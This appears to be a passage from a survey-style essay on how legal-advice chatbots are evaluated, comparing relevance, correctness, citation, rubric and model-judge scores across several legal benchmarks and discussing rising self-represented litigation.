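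The more willing people are to act on advice, the more good or harm it does. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's advice about deposits is good and leaves each person who follows it £500 better off than they would otherwise have been, while the other 40% leaves them £300 worse off. On average, people who act gain £180 (0.6 × £500 − 0.4 × £300). If bad advice instead costs them £1,000, because they go to court and lose, the average becomes a loss of £100. Persuading more people to act would then do harm on average, whereas in the first case it would help. These amounts are invented, and no study has measured the real ones. The experiments therefore can't show whether people's confidence in models does good or harm, and a rating in an online survey may not predict what someone will do about their own landlord.

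### The facts were already in the questions

Neither the professors' study nor the Vals study tested a consultation. A question about a swimming race includes every fact needed to answer it, and Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction's law to search. Real clients leave out facts that matter, as the law students and other undergraduates in the *LexPilot* experiment did, so a model that explains contract law better than a professor can still give them bad advice if they forget to mention a relevant email.

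This is a strong objection to using either result as evidence that models give better advice than lawyers. Both studies also removed one of the lawyer's main advantages, because the professors and lawyers couldn't ask questions before answering. But the objection doesn't refute the fourth view, because people reading a leaflet or a website won't be asked about the email either. For them, a chatbot that asks one useful question may be an improvement.

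Escher and colleagues tested 23 models in something closer to a consultation. They took 65 immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law cases about people who had received legal help from nonlawyers. They turned each case into a first-person description of the problem, followed by three requests for help, and classified 58.4% of the models' responses as legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Four lawyers then reviewed 40 of the immigration, foreclosure and personal injury conversations. They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice, and their main complaint was that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, some suggested steps would have made migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them.

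A migrant who took no action might have been safer than one who followed that advice. This weakens the claim that imperfect help must be better than none. The claim is more plausible when the client can at worst recover nothing, as in many deposit disputes, than when a mistake can lead to deportation. However, Escher and colleagues deliberately chose high-stakes areas, and the lawyers didn't review advice from friends, websites or unlicensed advisers. Their findings show that the chatbots fell short of a competent lawyer, but not whether the chatbots' advice was worse than what these people would otherwise have found.

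It is also unclear how many chatbot users would otherwise have had no help. In the JUSTICE survey, nearly all chatbot users had used other sources too. They were somewhat more likely than other people to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, and they were more often in work. For most of them, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot plus other help and that other help alone.

The University of Sussex describes a tenant who came to its housing clinic with nine legal claims after using AI. The issues were real and the structure was logical, but some of the advice was incomplete or subtly wrong. Only the claim about the deposit was feasible, and the clinic could correct the rest. The tenant might never have brought any claim without AI, but she might also have brought the eight weak ones if she hadn't gone to the clinic.

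### No trial with and without a chatbot

The best test would be to give a chatbot to a random half of a group of people with real legal problems, let the others find help as usual, and compare what happens to their deposits, jobs or debts. No published study appears to have done this, even with invented problems, so the most important comparison for this view is missing.

The closest study to such a comparison is *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis. More than 900 people read a legal scenario, said what they would do, and then discussed it with a chatbot. They were randomly assigned to first see a warning, a marketing claim about the model's bar exam performance, or neither. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust. But every group used the chatbot, and the experiment measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it improved their decisions.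 Before the experiment, 21% of participants had asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those had acted on it.

Court records offer indirect evidence that people without lawyers are using chatbots. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases and found that the share in which someone represented themselves rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The rise was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, as one would expect if chatbots were drafting them. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's data cannot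 prove that AI caused the increase. The objection is fair, because court records don't normally show who used a chatbot.

More lawsuits don't necessarily mean that more people get what the law owes them. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, some research finds that AI has had little effect on outcomes, while other data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites research showing that federal plaintiffs without lawyers already lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

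A falling success rate wouldn't prove that chatbots make people worse off either. Suppose that 100 people sue without a lawyer and four win. Chatbots then encourage another 50 to sue, most with weaker cases, and one wins. The success rate drops from 4% to 3.3%, although one more person has won and the original 100 have done no worse. The other 49 have spent time and money on cases they lost, and the people they sued have had to respond. To judge whether this is an improvement, we would need to know how much the winner recovered and how much time and money everyone else spent, not just how many cases were won.

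## Whether an answer that sounds relevant is likely to be correct

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) that relevance was almost useless as a guide to correctness in 11,055 answers about Colombian law. One reason is that "relevance" has several meanings, and the usual automatic score measures only the one that is easiest to satisfy. People without a lawyer may still treat a relevant reply as probably correct, because they can easily see whether it is about the right problem but usually can't check whether it states the law correctly. Developers may do the same, because software can score relevance without a lawyer or a reference answer.

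### Four meanings of relevance

The deposit example shows how the meanings differ.

| What "relevant" can mean | A reply to the deposit question that fails |
|---|---|
| The reply addresses the question asked | It explains how landlords set deposits, when the client asked how to recover one |
| The cited law bears on the problem | It relies on section 40, which covers business premises |
| The law belongs to the right jurisdiction | It describes another country's tenancy law |
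| The content is useful to this client | It explains how to claim double the deposit to someone whose landlord sent a list in time |

A reply can address the question and still fail in the other three ways. Most clients can judge only whether it addresses the question, and perhaps whether it names the right country. To tell whether section 40 bears on the problem, they would need to know what section 40 covers. Studies also use "relevance" to mean different things. LegalHalBench's statute relevance score, for instance, rates the cited law, not the whole reply.

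### Answers to a neighbouring question

It can be hard to tell whether a reply even addresses the question. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and found that many of their errors came from not answering the question asked.

One example is an exam question about Switzerland's Private International Law Act. Two people living in Switzerland and one living in France sign a contract that sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. One of the Swiss residents now wants to start arbitration against the other. The question is whether the Act applies in deciding if the arbitration clause is valid. According to the reference answer, it does not, because the Act's chapter on arbitration requires at least one party from outside Switzerland, and the country's highest court counts only the parties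 to the proceedings, who both live in Switzerland.

The model instead explained which country's law governs the clause and concluded that the Act applied. A language model judge scored the answer 0.2 out of 1. The reference answer describes the court's reading as disputed, but the model's answer never discussed where the parties lived, so it supported neither side of that dispute.

A reader without legal training would probably accept this reply because it names the right Act, discusses the right clause and ends with a clear conclusion. Fan and colleagues describe such misreadings as frequent but give no rate. Clients' questions are usually less precise than the exam questions in their study. If someone asks "can my landlord do this?", a model could answer any of several related questions instead of the one the client meant.

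### Relevance as coverage of key points

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pub-LawBench*, use a much more demanding definition. They designed their benchmark around what the general public needs from legal AI, and define content relevance as the share of the reference text's key points that the model's text contains:

Content relevance = (key points that the model's text contains) / (all key points in the reference)

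GPT-4o lists the key points in the reference answer and looks for each one in the reply. The invented deposit reply contains two of the reference answer's three rules, if the scorer overlooks the wrong section number, so it would score 67%. Relevance defined this way is part of correctness, because a text can score well only by including much of the right content. But the score doesn't depend on anything else in the text, so adding ten false statements to the deposit reply would leave it at 67%.

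Zheng and colleagues report this score only for four drafting tasks (summarising facts, arguing a defence, writing a court's reasoning and writing a judgment), not for the benchmark's short questions and answers, which are closer to a consultation. Gemini 3 had the highest average, 85.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 83.9%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, reached 81.8%, well above DeepSeek-V3 at 64.9%. SaulLM-7B, a small legal model trained only on English, had the highest score for judgments, 89.7%, although the judgments were in Chinese.

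Zheng and colleagues also measured entailment, meaning how far the reference text logically supports what the model wrote. For summaries of facts, Qwen2.5-7B covered 87% of the key points but scored 0.08 out of 1 for entailment. Gemini 3 covered 93% and scored 0.53. They infer that models often include the right keywords without sound reasoning. They warn that this "misleading relevance" is more dangerous to the public than complete irrelevance, because it looks helpful.

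The entailment scores only weakly support that inference. A summary that adds true details from the case file would also score low, because the reference leaves those details out. One of their examples supports the warning better. In a dispute about a developer who had blocked a neighbour's access with waste, Gemini 3 relied on China's Property Law, which is no longer in force. The law covered the right subject, and few members of the public would have noticed the problem.

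*Pub-LawBench* includes a separate citation score designed to catch such errors. It multiplies the share of cited provisions that appear in an official database by the share of those found there that suit the case. If nine of ten provisions appear in the database and six of the nine suit the case, the score is 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6.

### How RAGAS scores relevancy

The Colombian study used RAGAS, a popular free software library for scoring answers. *RAGAs* (Es, James and colleagues, 2024) introduced the library to evaluate retrieval systems without expert-written answers. Relevancy is one of several scores it offers, and was meant to cover only one aspect of an answer.

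The relevancy score works backwards from the answer, as the documentation page Ragas' *Answer Relevancy* explains. A language model reads the answer and writes three questions that it could be answering. Software then converts these questions and the original one into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It compares them using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score is the average over the N rebuilt questions:

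Relevancy = (1/N) × Σ cosine similarity(rebuilt questionᵢ, original question)

In the documentation's example, the question is "When was the first super bowl?" and the answer, which gives the date as 15 January 1967, scores 0.92. The calculation doesn't check the date, so an answer that said 1977 would produce much the same rebuilt questions and score. Similarly, "you have two years to claim" and "you have six months to claim" both produce the rebuilt question "how long does a tenant have to claim?"

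The score falls when an answer is incomplete. If someone asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer gives only the location, the rebuilt questions will all be about location. But the score would probably not reflect the error in the Swiss example, because a question rebuilt from the model's answer, such as "which law governs the validity of the arbitration clause?", is very close in wording and subject to the one in the exam.

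### How RAGAS scores correctness

The correctness score requires a reference answer. According to Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, a language model sorts the statements into those that appear in both answers, those that appear only in the model's answer (extra), and those that appear only in the reference (missing). These counts give a factual F1 score:

F1 = matching / (matching + 0.5 × (extra + missing))

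The software then combines this with the semantic similarity of the two answers, based on their embeddings. The Colombian study used the default weights:

Correctness = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × semantic similarity

In the deposit reply, two claims match the reference, the 30-day rule and the right to double the deposit. Three claims are extra, the interest, the two-year limit and the written demand. The reply omits one reference fact, the six-month limit. The F1 score is 2 / (2 + 0.5 × (3 + 1)) = 0.5. Assuming a semantic similarity of 0.9, correctness is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6.

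This result depends on how the scorer treats the wrong section number. A stricter scorer would count the double deposit as one extra statement and one missing fact, which lowers the score to 0.41. Correcting the time limit, the most dangerous error, would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.79, because the false limit counts as both an extra statement and a missing fact. Deleting the sensible advice to send a written demand would also raise the score, to 0.65.

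### The Colombian benchmark

Manrique and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,042 questions across ten areas of Colombian law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and experts checked them all. Most areas had only one expert evaluator, so the study has no measure of how far experts would agree on the reference answers. There are three kinds of question:

- **Multiple choice (305):** four options, one of them correct.
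- **Semi-open (682):** a short answer on a specific point, such as when a trade agreement came into force.
- **Open-ended (55):** a legal analysis of a set of facts, such as a ransomware attack on a health insurer.

Fifteen models, with no retrieval or internet access, each answered the 737 questions that required written answers, for a total of 11,055 answers. Each answer's correctness score is the average of the scores two language models gave it. The table shows six of the fifteen models.

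| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Relevancy | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 0.792 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 0.758 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.672 | 0.824 | 0.340 |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.695 | 0.778 | 0.330 |
| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.584 | 0.811 | 0.309 |

Average relevancy ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but no model scored above 0.451 for correctness. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.08 across all the written answers, and the correlation within a single model's answers averaged 0.10.

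One of the hardest questions was which magistrate wrote a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling on judges' use of AI. The average correctness score was 0.07. But any answer that names a magistrate, even the wrong one, can sound relevant because the question can be inferred from it.

The correlation would probably have been higher if the models had given more irrelevant answers. An answer about Spanish law, or about a different ruling, should score badly for both relevancy and correctness. But nearly all the answers were on topic, so relevancy scores varied too little to predict much. The result therefore shows only that, among on-topic answers, a slightly higher relevancy score is almost no help in predicting whether an answer is correct. This is usually the situation for users of current chatbots, who rarely get off-topic replies.

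Similarly, human reviewers in the study of legal questions set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney found that nearly all the responses answered the question but more than half contained a hallucination.

Across the 15 models, the correlation between average relevancy and average correctness was −0.46. This suggests that models with more relevant answers tend to be less correct, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is 0.08, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 8% of the time if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually require less than 5%. GPT-5.4 is an exception to the trend, with the best correctness score and above-average relevancy.

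Answer length may explain part of the trend. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the shortest answers, averaging 72 words, and had the highest relevancy. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the longest, averaging 150 words, and had the second-lowest. The original question is easy to rebuild from a short answer, but a long answer that mentions exceptions and related rules suggests other questions too. Models that wrote longer answers also tended to score higher for correctness, with a correlation of 0.78. Adding useful detail could therefore make a model score lower for relevancy and higher for correctness.

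The benchmark's questions differ from what clients ask. Seven of the ten hardest written questions require exact recall, such as the name of a magistrate or the number of an article in a recent statute. A client rarely needs to know who wrote a ruling. But the benchmark's questions are clear and include the relevant facts, which makes them easier to answer than questions in a real consultation.

### Why 0.45 does not mean that 45% of answers are right

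The correctness score gives partial credit, so its average is not the percentage of answers that are correct. Suppose a reference answer contains two facts, and a model states both and adds four other true statements about the same law. The F1 score is 2 / (2 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.5, and with a semantic similarity of 0.9 the final score is 0.6. The deposit reply, which gave a false time limit, also scored 0.6.

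An answer with no correct facts can also score above zero. If its wording is close enough to the reference for a similarity of 0.9, it scores 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. A model could therefore average 0.45 if 60% of its answers were entirely accurate but included extra detail, scoring 0.6 each, and the other 40% were entirely wrong, scoring 0.225 each (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.225). It could also average 0.45 by mixing true and false statements in every answer.

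Across all models, 39.2% of answers scored below 0.3, and only 5.9% scored above 0.7. More than half fell in between, where an answer may be partly wrong or may only contain more than the reference. Extra content matters most for the semi-open questions, where the reference may be a single name or article but the average answer is 91 words long. Answers to these questions averaged 0.364, compared with 0.475 for the open-ended ones.

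An average score below 0.5 doesn't show that a model gets most of its written answers wrong. Manrique and colleagues suggest from such a score that this could happen even with a model whose multiple-choice accuracy is 0.86, and they may be right. The scores are better suited to comparing models. That use has good support, because a second automatic judge with a different method ranked the 15 models almost identically.

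### Whether the cited law is the right law

That second judge, GPT-5.4, examined answers to 350 of the questions in more detail. It classified 53.2% of 5,140 citations as correct, 45.2% as wrong (a real provision or ruling that does not support the claim) and 1.6% as non-existent. As with Thai law, models rarely invented a source but often cited the wrong one.

This check is closer to the second meaning of relevance, whether the cited law bears on the problem. The models differed widely on it. GPT-5.4's citations were correct 90.3% of the time and Nemotron 49B's 23.1%. Yet their relevancy scores were nearly the same, 0.792 and 0.778, so a client who compared their replies by how well they addressed the question would see little difference.

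GPT-5.4 judged its own citations as well as the other models', so its 90.3% may be too high. A model that cites the wrong article for a matter could make the same mistake as a judge. Manrique and colleagues did find that GPT-5.4 gave its own answers lower overall scores than the experts did, but they did not make that comparison for citations.

The overall citation result has better support. A legal expert and two students checked a sample of the judge's decisions, with the students verifying each citation. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In this sample, the judge never flagged an answer whose citations they considered sound. All its mistakes were missed bad citations, so the true share of correct citations may be somewhat lower than 53.2%.

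### Whether the answer is useful

The expert team also rated 323 answers from the 15 models without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had rated them. The team rated 41.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the judge rated only 8.8% as useful. The judge missed about four in five of the answers that the experts found useful, so its ratings make the models look much worse than the experts' ratings do.

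The 41.8% is a share of answers, averaged over strong and weak models. It happens to be close to the best models' correctness scores, which instead give partial credit for facts.

The 41.8% figure also does not show how many answers would help a client, because no one in the study rated the answers from a client's point of view. A lawyer can use an answer that identifies the right issue but cites the wrong article, because the lawyer will look up the article, whereas a tenant might copy the wrong citation into a letter. Other answers may be more useful to a client than to a lawyer. A lawyer would learn nothing new from a plain statement that a landlord must return the deposit within 30 days, but it may be exactly what the tenant needs.

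### Whether it helps to ask several chatbots

The Colombian multiple-choice results suggest that agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A client who doubts a relevant-sounding answer, such as a time limit, and checks it with other chatbots may therefore get the same mistake from all of them.

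Taking the majority answer of all 15 models gave an accuracy of 84.3%, which was lower than the best model's 90.5% but higher than that of 11 of the models. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. This is true for someone who already uses one of the best models, but consulting other models could still help someone who uses a weak one.

### What relevance scores can be used for

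A relevance score is most useful for finding replies that go off topic or answer only part of the question. Some evidence suggests that it matches human judgments. In three small experiments, each with 30 non-legal questions, *ragR* (2026) found average relevance scores of 0.88 to 0.95, while human ratings averaged 0.96 to 1. But in two of the experiments people rated every answer fully relevant, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well the score detects irrelevant answers.

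The relevancy score is also poor at detecting answers based on the wrong source. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) tested a retrieval system on 715 questions about telecoms standards. In one set-up, average factual correctness was 0.77 when the search had found the right passage and 0.22 when it had found the wrong one, but relevancy fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. Similarly, a legal system that retrieves the rules for business premises could give a tenant asking about their home a wrong answer that still seems relevant.

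The meaning of a relevancy score of 0.8 depends on the model that produces the embeddings. When Roychowdhury and colleagues changed that model, average relevancy for answers based on the right passage ranged from 0.55 to 0.90, while factual correctness stayed at about 0.77. A developer can compare two versions of a chatbot using the same scoring set-up and investigate if relevancy drops sharply, but a pass mark from one set-up may be far too strict or too lenient in another.

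Multiple-choice accuracy is a much better guide than relevancy for choosing a model. In the Colombian study, its correlation with the correctness of written answers was 0.94 across the models, but it can't show whether a particular answer is right.

Manrique and colleagues advise against using relevance scores to decide which legal answers reach users. Such a filter would let through a reply that gives a false time limit, because it would still be on topic. It could also block some of the best replies. For example, when a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, the chatbot might first ask whether the landlord has sent any emails about deductions. The tenant's right to double the deposit depends on whether the landlord sent any, but the reply could get a low relevance score because the questions rebuilt from it may look quite unlike the tenant's.

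## Whether automatic scores can stand in for lawyers' judgement

A benchmark can produce thousands of answers, and few research groups can pay lawyers to read them all. Researchers have therefore used software to score them, at first by counting the words each answer shares with a reference answer, and more recently by asking a language model to judge them. Such a score may show which of two models is better without showing whether either is good enough to advise a client.

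### Counting shared words

*LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), an early Chinese benchmark, scored answers to 916 consultation questions by word overlap. It used ROUGE, a family of scores developed for judging summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Each answer's score was the average of the three.

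Suppose the reference answer is "you have six months to claim" and a model writes "you have two years to claim". Four of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. They are in the same order, so ROUGE-L is also 0.67. Two of the five word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.40. The table compares this wrong answer with a correct one in different words.

| Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
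|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You have two years to claim" (false) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| "The deadline is six months" (true) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The false answer scores almost twice as high as the true one. In a longer answer, the error barely lowers the score. If the sentence about the time limit is part of a 100-word answer that otherwise repeats the reference word for word, 98 of the 100 words match and ROUGE-1 is 0.98.

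Even so, the scores in *LAiW* put models in nearly the same order as legal experts did. The experts compared consultation answers from six models with reference answers and chose the more satisfactory one. They preferred GPT-4's answers in 85% of comparisons, ChatGPT's in 79% and those of the legal model LexiLaw in 24%. The ROUGE ranking reversed the top two models but otherwise matched the experts' ranking, in which two models tied for third. But the experts were asked to judge the consultation answers on fluency, relevance and comprehensibility, not accuracy. Several of the models were also small and wrote poorly. Garbled answers share few words with the reference and put off human readers, which may be enough to explain the similar rankings.

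### Similar wording, different law

Current models all write fluently, so word-overlap scores are less informative. Hu and colleagues still list one, ROUGE-L, among the common measures for generated legal text, along with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare words by meaning instead of spelling.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Case Law* how badly both can mislead. They collected questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and used the officials' replies as reference answers. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area. The researchers gave five models the provisions needed to answer, then had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was factually correct and complete enough compared with the official reply.

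| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 59.7 | 18.0% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 38.5 | 61.6 | 47.3% |
| Exaone 3.5 2.4B | 37.1 | 60.1 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 66.3 | 59.0% |
| HyperCLOVA 1.5B | 25.7 | 64.8 | 26.6% |

Three models have almost the same ROUGE-L score, but GPT-4o graded 47% of one model's answers correct and only 14% and 18% of the others'. GPT-4o's own answers ranked first for correctness despite a much lower ROUGE-L score. One likely reason is that officials quote the provisions in their replies, so a model can raise its score by copying from the same provisions without applying them correctly. GPT-4o has the highest BERTScore, but HyperCLOVA has the second highest, well above that of a model with far more correct answers.

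GPT-4o scored its own answers here, so its lead needs checking against human judgements, which must be collected reliably.

### How people label errors

Researchers who ask people to label errors have to decide who will do the labelling, what unit to label, which categories to use and how to handle disagreements. Each choice affects the result. For example, the invented deposit reply counts as one flawed answer out of one if labellers judge whole answers, but as three wrong claims out of five if they judge each claim.

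*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) describes a full annotation scheme. Four models from 2024 or earlier explained 60 articles of Vietnamese law in simple terms, with a practical example for each. Every model explained each article twice, which gave 480 explanations. Five trained law students labelled them using nine categories that Le had developed with legal experts. The table uses invented examples of a model explaining the Tenancy Act.

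| Category | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of core elements | Leaves out a main condition, party, right or duty | Doesn't mention the 30 days |
| Omission of exceptions | Leaves out an exception or limit | Doesn't mention that lodgers fall outside the Act |
| Hallucination | Invents information or legal consequences | Says the landlord must pay a fine |
| Misinterpretation | Explains a legal term wrongly | Defines a lodger as a kind of tenant |
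| Oversimplification | Loses an important legal nuance | "Landlords must always return deposits" |
| Cross-reference failure | Ignores another article that the text refers to | Explains section 22 without the duty in section 12 |
| Internal contradiction | Contradicts itself | Gives the time limit as six months, then two years |
| Irrelevant example | Gives an example that does not match the provision | Describes the lease of a shop |
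| Incorrect example | Gives a fitting example but draws the wrong conclusion | Awards double the deposit although the landlord sent a list on day 20 |

Two students labelled each explanation independently, then settled their disagreements in a group session led by the main researcher. Other teams take a majority vote among three annotators or send disputes to someone more senior. All these methods produce one final label, which makes the data easier to use but hides how doubtful the label was. A discussion can also end with the less confident person giving way.

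Some disagreement arises because the categories overlap. For example, an explanation that leaves out lodgers could be classed as omitting an exception or as oversimplifying. The scheme also suits explaining a known article of law better than it would suit a consultation, because it has no category for failing to ask about a missing fact or for relying on another country's law.

The students also rated each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 5, and the ratings and error counts disagree. Claude 3 Opus had the best average accuracy, 4.71, but the students found 196 errors in its 120 explanations. Grok-1 scored 4.39 with 89 errors. Le concludes that a high accuracy score can hide serious mistakes, such as the 41 times Claude 3 Opus misinterpreted a legal term. The disagreement may be partly because clarity made up 20% of the accuracy rating. But error counts treat a poorly chosen example the same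 as an invented penalty, so evaluators still have to decide what to measure when people do the scoring.

### What kappa adds to a percentage

The two students' labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 before the group session. An invented example helps explain this figure. Two annotators each judge whether 100 claims contain an error. Both find an error in 20 claims, and neither finds one in 70. They disagree on the other 10, where each annotator finds an error in five that the other does not, so they agree on 90% of the claims.

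Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each annotator found errors in 25 claims, so two people who handed out the same number of labels at random would both say "error" 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25) and both say "no error" 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Together that makes 62.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually filled:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73

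Now suppose errors are rare. The annotators both find an error in only two claims, both find none in 88, and disagree about 10 as before. They still agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement rises to 87% and kappa falls to 0.23. When one of them finds an error, the other usually doesn't. This matters for legal advice because the most dangerous errors, such as a false time limit, may be among the rarest. A single kappa for nine categories can also hide poor agreement on one of them.

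### Rubrics for the questions a model asks

Rubrics are meant to make both human and automatic scoring more precise. The scorer checks the answer against a list of specific points, each worth a set amount, instead of giving one overall mark.

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains about 12,500 rubric items for 850 questions on Chinese law. Its 39 annotators were practising lawyers and doctoral students who had passed the national legal qualification exam. One expert drafted each case and its reference answer, a second reviewed the draft blind, and senior experts settled any remaining disputes. Each question took about three hours.

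Most of the benchmark consists of case analysis, and only 60 questions are consultations. For these, the experts turned court judgments into stories with missing, misleading or contradictory facts. In one, a woman says that a trading company hired her for 16,000 yuan a month and never paid her. The social insurance records name the company as her employer, but they prove much less than she suggests, because the shareholder who introduced her was her boyfriend, she had given him the money for the insurance payments, and the customers she dealt with were his.

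The model must list at least 25 questions for the client and write nothing else. A question earns three points if it targets a fact that decides the case, two for a fact with a substantial effect, and one for a detail. Vague, biased or harmful questions lose points, and suggesting something like forging evidence cancels the whole score. The final score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

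GPT-5.2 had the highest consultation score, 79.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 78.7% and Qwen3-Max with 75.8%. GPT-4o scored 47.9%. The best scores look better than those in DLawBench, where GPT-5.5 carried out only 58% of the experts' questions and checks. But in the consultation test a model can ask 25 questions at once, so it doesn't have to choose between them, and it never has to react to an evasive reply. Few clients would answer such a long list.

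Shi and colleagues also give an example of how much a rubric can change a score. A couple had divorced only on paper, to qualify to buy property while keeping their public rental housing, and then fell out over lottery winnings. A model judge gave an answer about the dispute 76.5 points out of 80 without a rubric, but 49 with one. The answer did not explain why the couple divorced, left out a relevant article on dividing jointly owned property, and considered fraud but not whether a serious misunderstanding made a receipt invalid. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so the gap may be unusually large.

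### Rubrics for the advice itself

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests the advice that models give. Its benchmark has 649 questions on Chinese law, of which 473 are consultations and the rest are in the style of the judicial exam. Most of the consultations come from a pool of more than 50,000 real queries. The researchers selected queries for qualities such as completeness and rewrote unclear ones, which removed some of the difficulty of a real consultation.

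Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria, about 22 for each consultation. Every criterion has a yes-or-no answer and is worth between −10 and +10 points. In one case, a man repeatedly sent money to a friend he had feelings for and later sued her for repayment, claiming it was a loan. An answer earns seven points for citing the relevant court interpretation and explaining that transfer records alone don't prove a loan. It earns six for naming at least three facts in her favour, such as her earlier refusal to borrow from him. It loses eight if it accepts without question that the money was a loan, and six if it advises her to admit to a loan in return for lower interest.

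An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points. An invented rubric for the deposit question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Does the deposit reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the landlord had 30 days to return the deposit or list deductions | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says the tenant can claim double if the landlord did neither | +7 | Yes | 7 |
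| Cites section 22 for the double deposit | +2 | No | 0 |
| Says the claim expires after six months | +8 | No | 0 |
| Asks whether the landlord sent any list of deductions | +6 | No | 0 |
| Gives a time limit longer than the law allows | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| **Total** | **28 available** | | **2** |

The reply scores 2/28, or 7%. Without the penalty it would score 43%. Unlike the share of correct statutes or the word-overlap scores, a rubric can therefore make one dangerous error outweigh several correct statements. It can also reward a question that the client needed to hear. But the score depends heavily on the weights the experts choose. If they had set the penalty at −4, the same reply would score 29%.

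Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview had the best overall scores, about 75% each, and both scored about 73% on consultations. Most of the stronger models did better on the exam questions than on consultations. The 14 strongest models scored 85–95% for clarity and structure, but only 38–70% for legal accuracy.

GPT-5.2's results show how much a score depends on what the rubric rewards. The model came first for consultation in PLawBench, but on the consultations in LexRubric it scored only 57.2%, lower than 12 of the other 17 models, and 37.8% for legal accuracy. These results are compatible, because a model can be good at finding out what happened but poor at stating Chinese law. Reading only one of the benchmarks would give a wrong impression of how well GPT-5.2 handles a consultation.

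### The case for model judges

Chen and colleagues checked 18 models' answers against 12,337 criteria, which took more than 222,000 decisions. As the judge, they used Qwen3.6-27B, a language model small enough to run cheaply. A model judge can apply the same criteria to every answer, and others can reuse it to test new models. Salinas and colleagues used one to add newer models to their comparison after the law professors had finished. According to Hu and colleagues, a Chinese legal AI competition also used model judges in its 2024 consultation track to score the accuracy of the law and citations and the coherence of the dialogue.

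Yes-or-no criteria should make the judge's task easier, because the experts who set the points have already decided how much a missing exception matters. To test the results, three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions. On average, the judge ranked 90% of the 15 possible pairs of models in the same order as an expert did, so the two typically differed on one or two pairs.

Three other model judges, from different companies, agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on which model ranked higher in 98.7–99.4% of pairs of models. This makes it unlikely that Qwen3.6-Max-Preview ranks high because the judge is from its own family. But four of the 18 models scored no higher than 18%, and 56 of the 153 pairs compare one of these four with one of the other 14. Any competent judge would rank those pairs correctly. Model judges may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other is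 weaker evidence than their agreement with lawyers.

Saving money may be a weaker reason to use model judges than it seems. Each expert's scoring cost about $1.50 per question, which covered all six answers. At that rate, having one expert score all 18 models on the whole benchmark would cost about $2,900. The rate is surprisingly low for checking around 19 criteria per answer, and careful lawyers elsewhere would surely charge more. But writing the reference answers and rubrics cost far more, about $154,000, and model judges did not replace that human work.

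### Agreement depends on the judge and the task

Studies report agreement in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly.

| Study | What people and the model judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct | 88.3% of answers |
| Shi and colleagues | Scores for questions to a client | Correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.47 for GPT-5.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which of two models is better | 90% of pairs |

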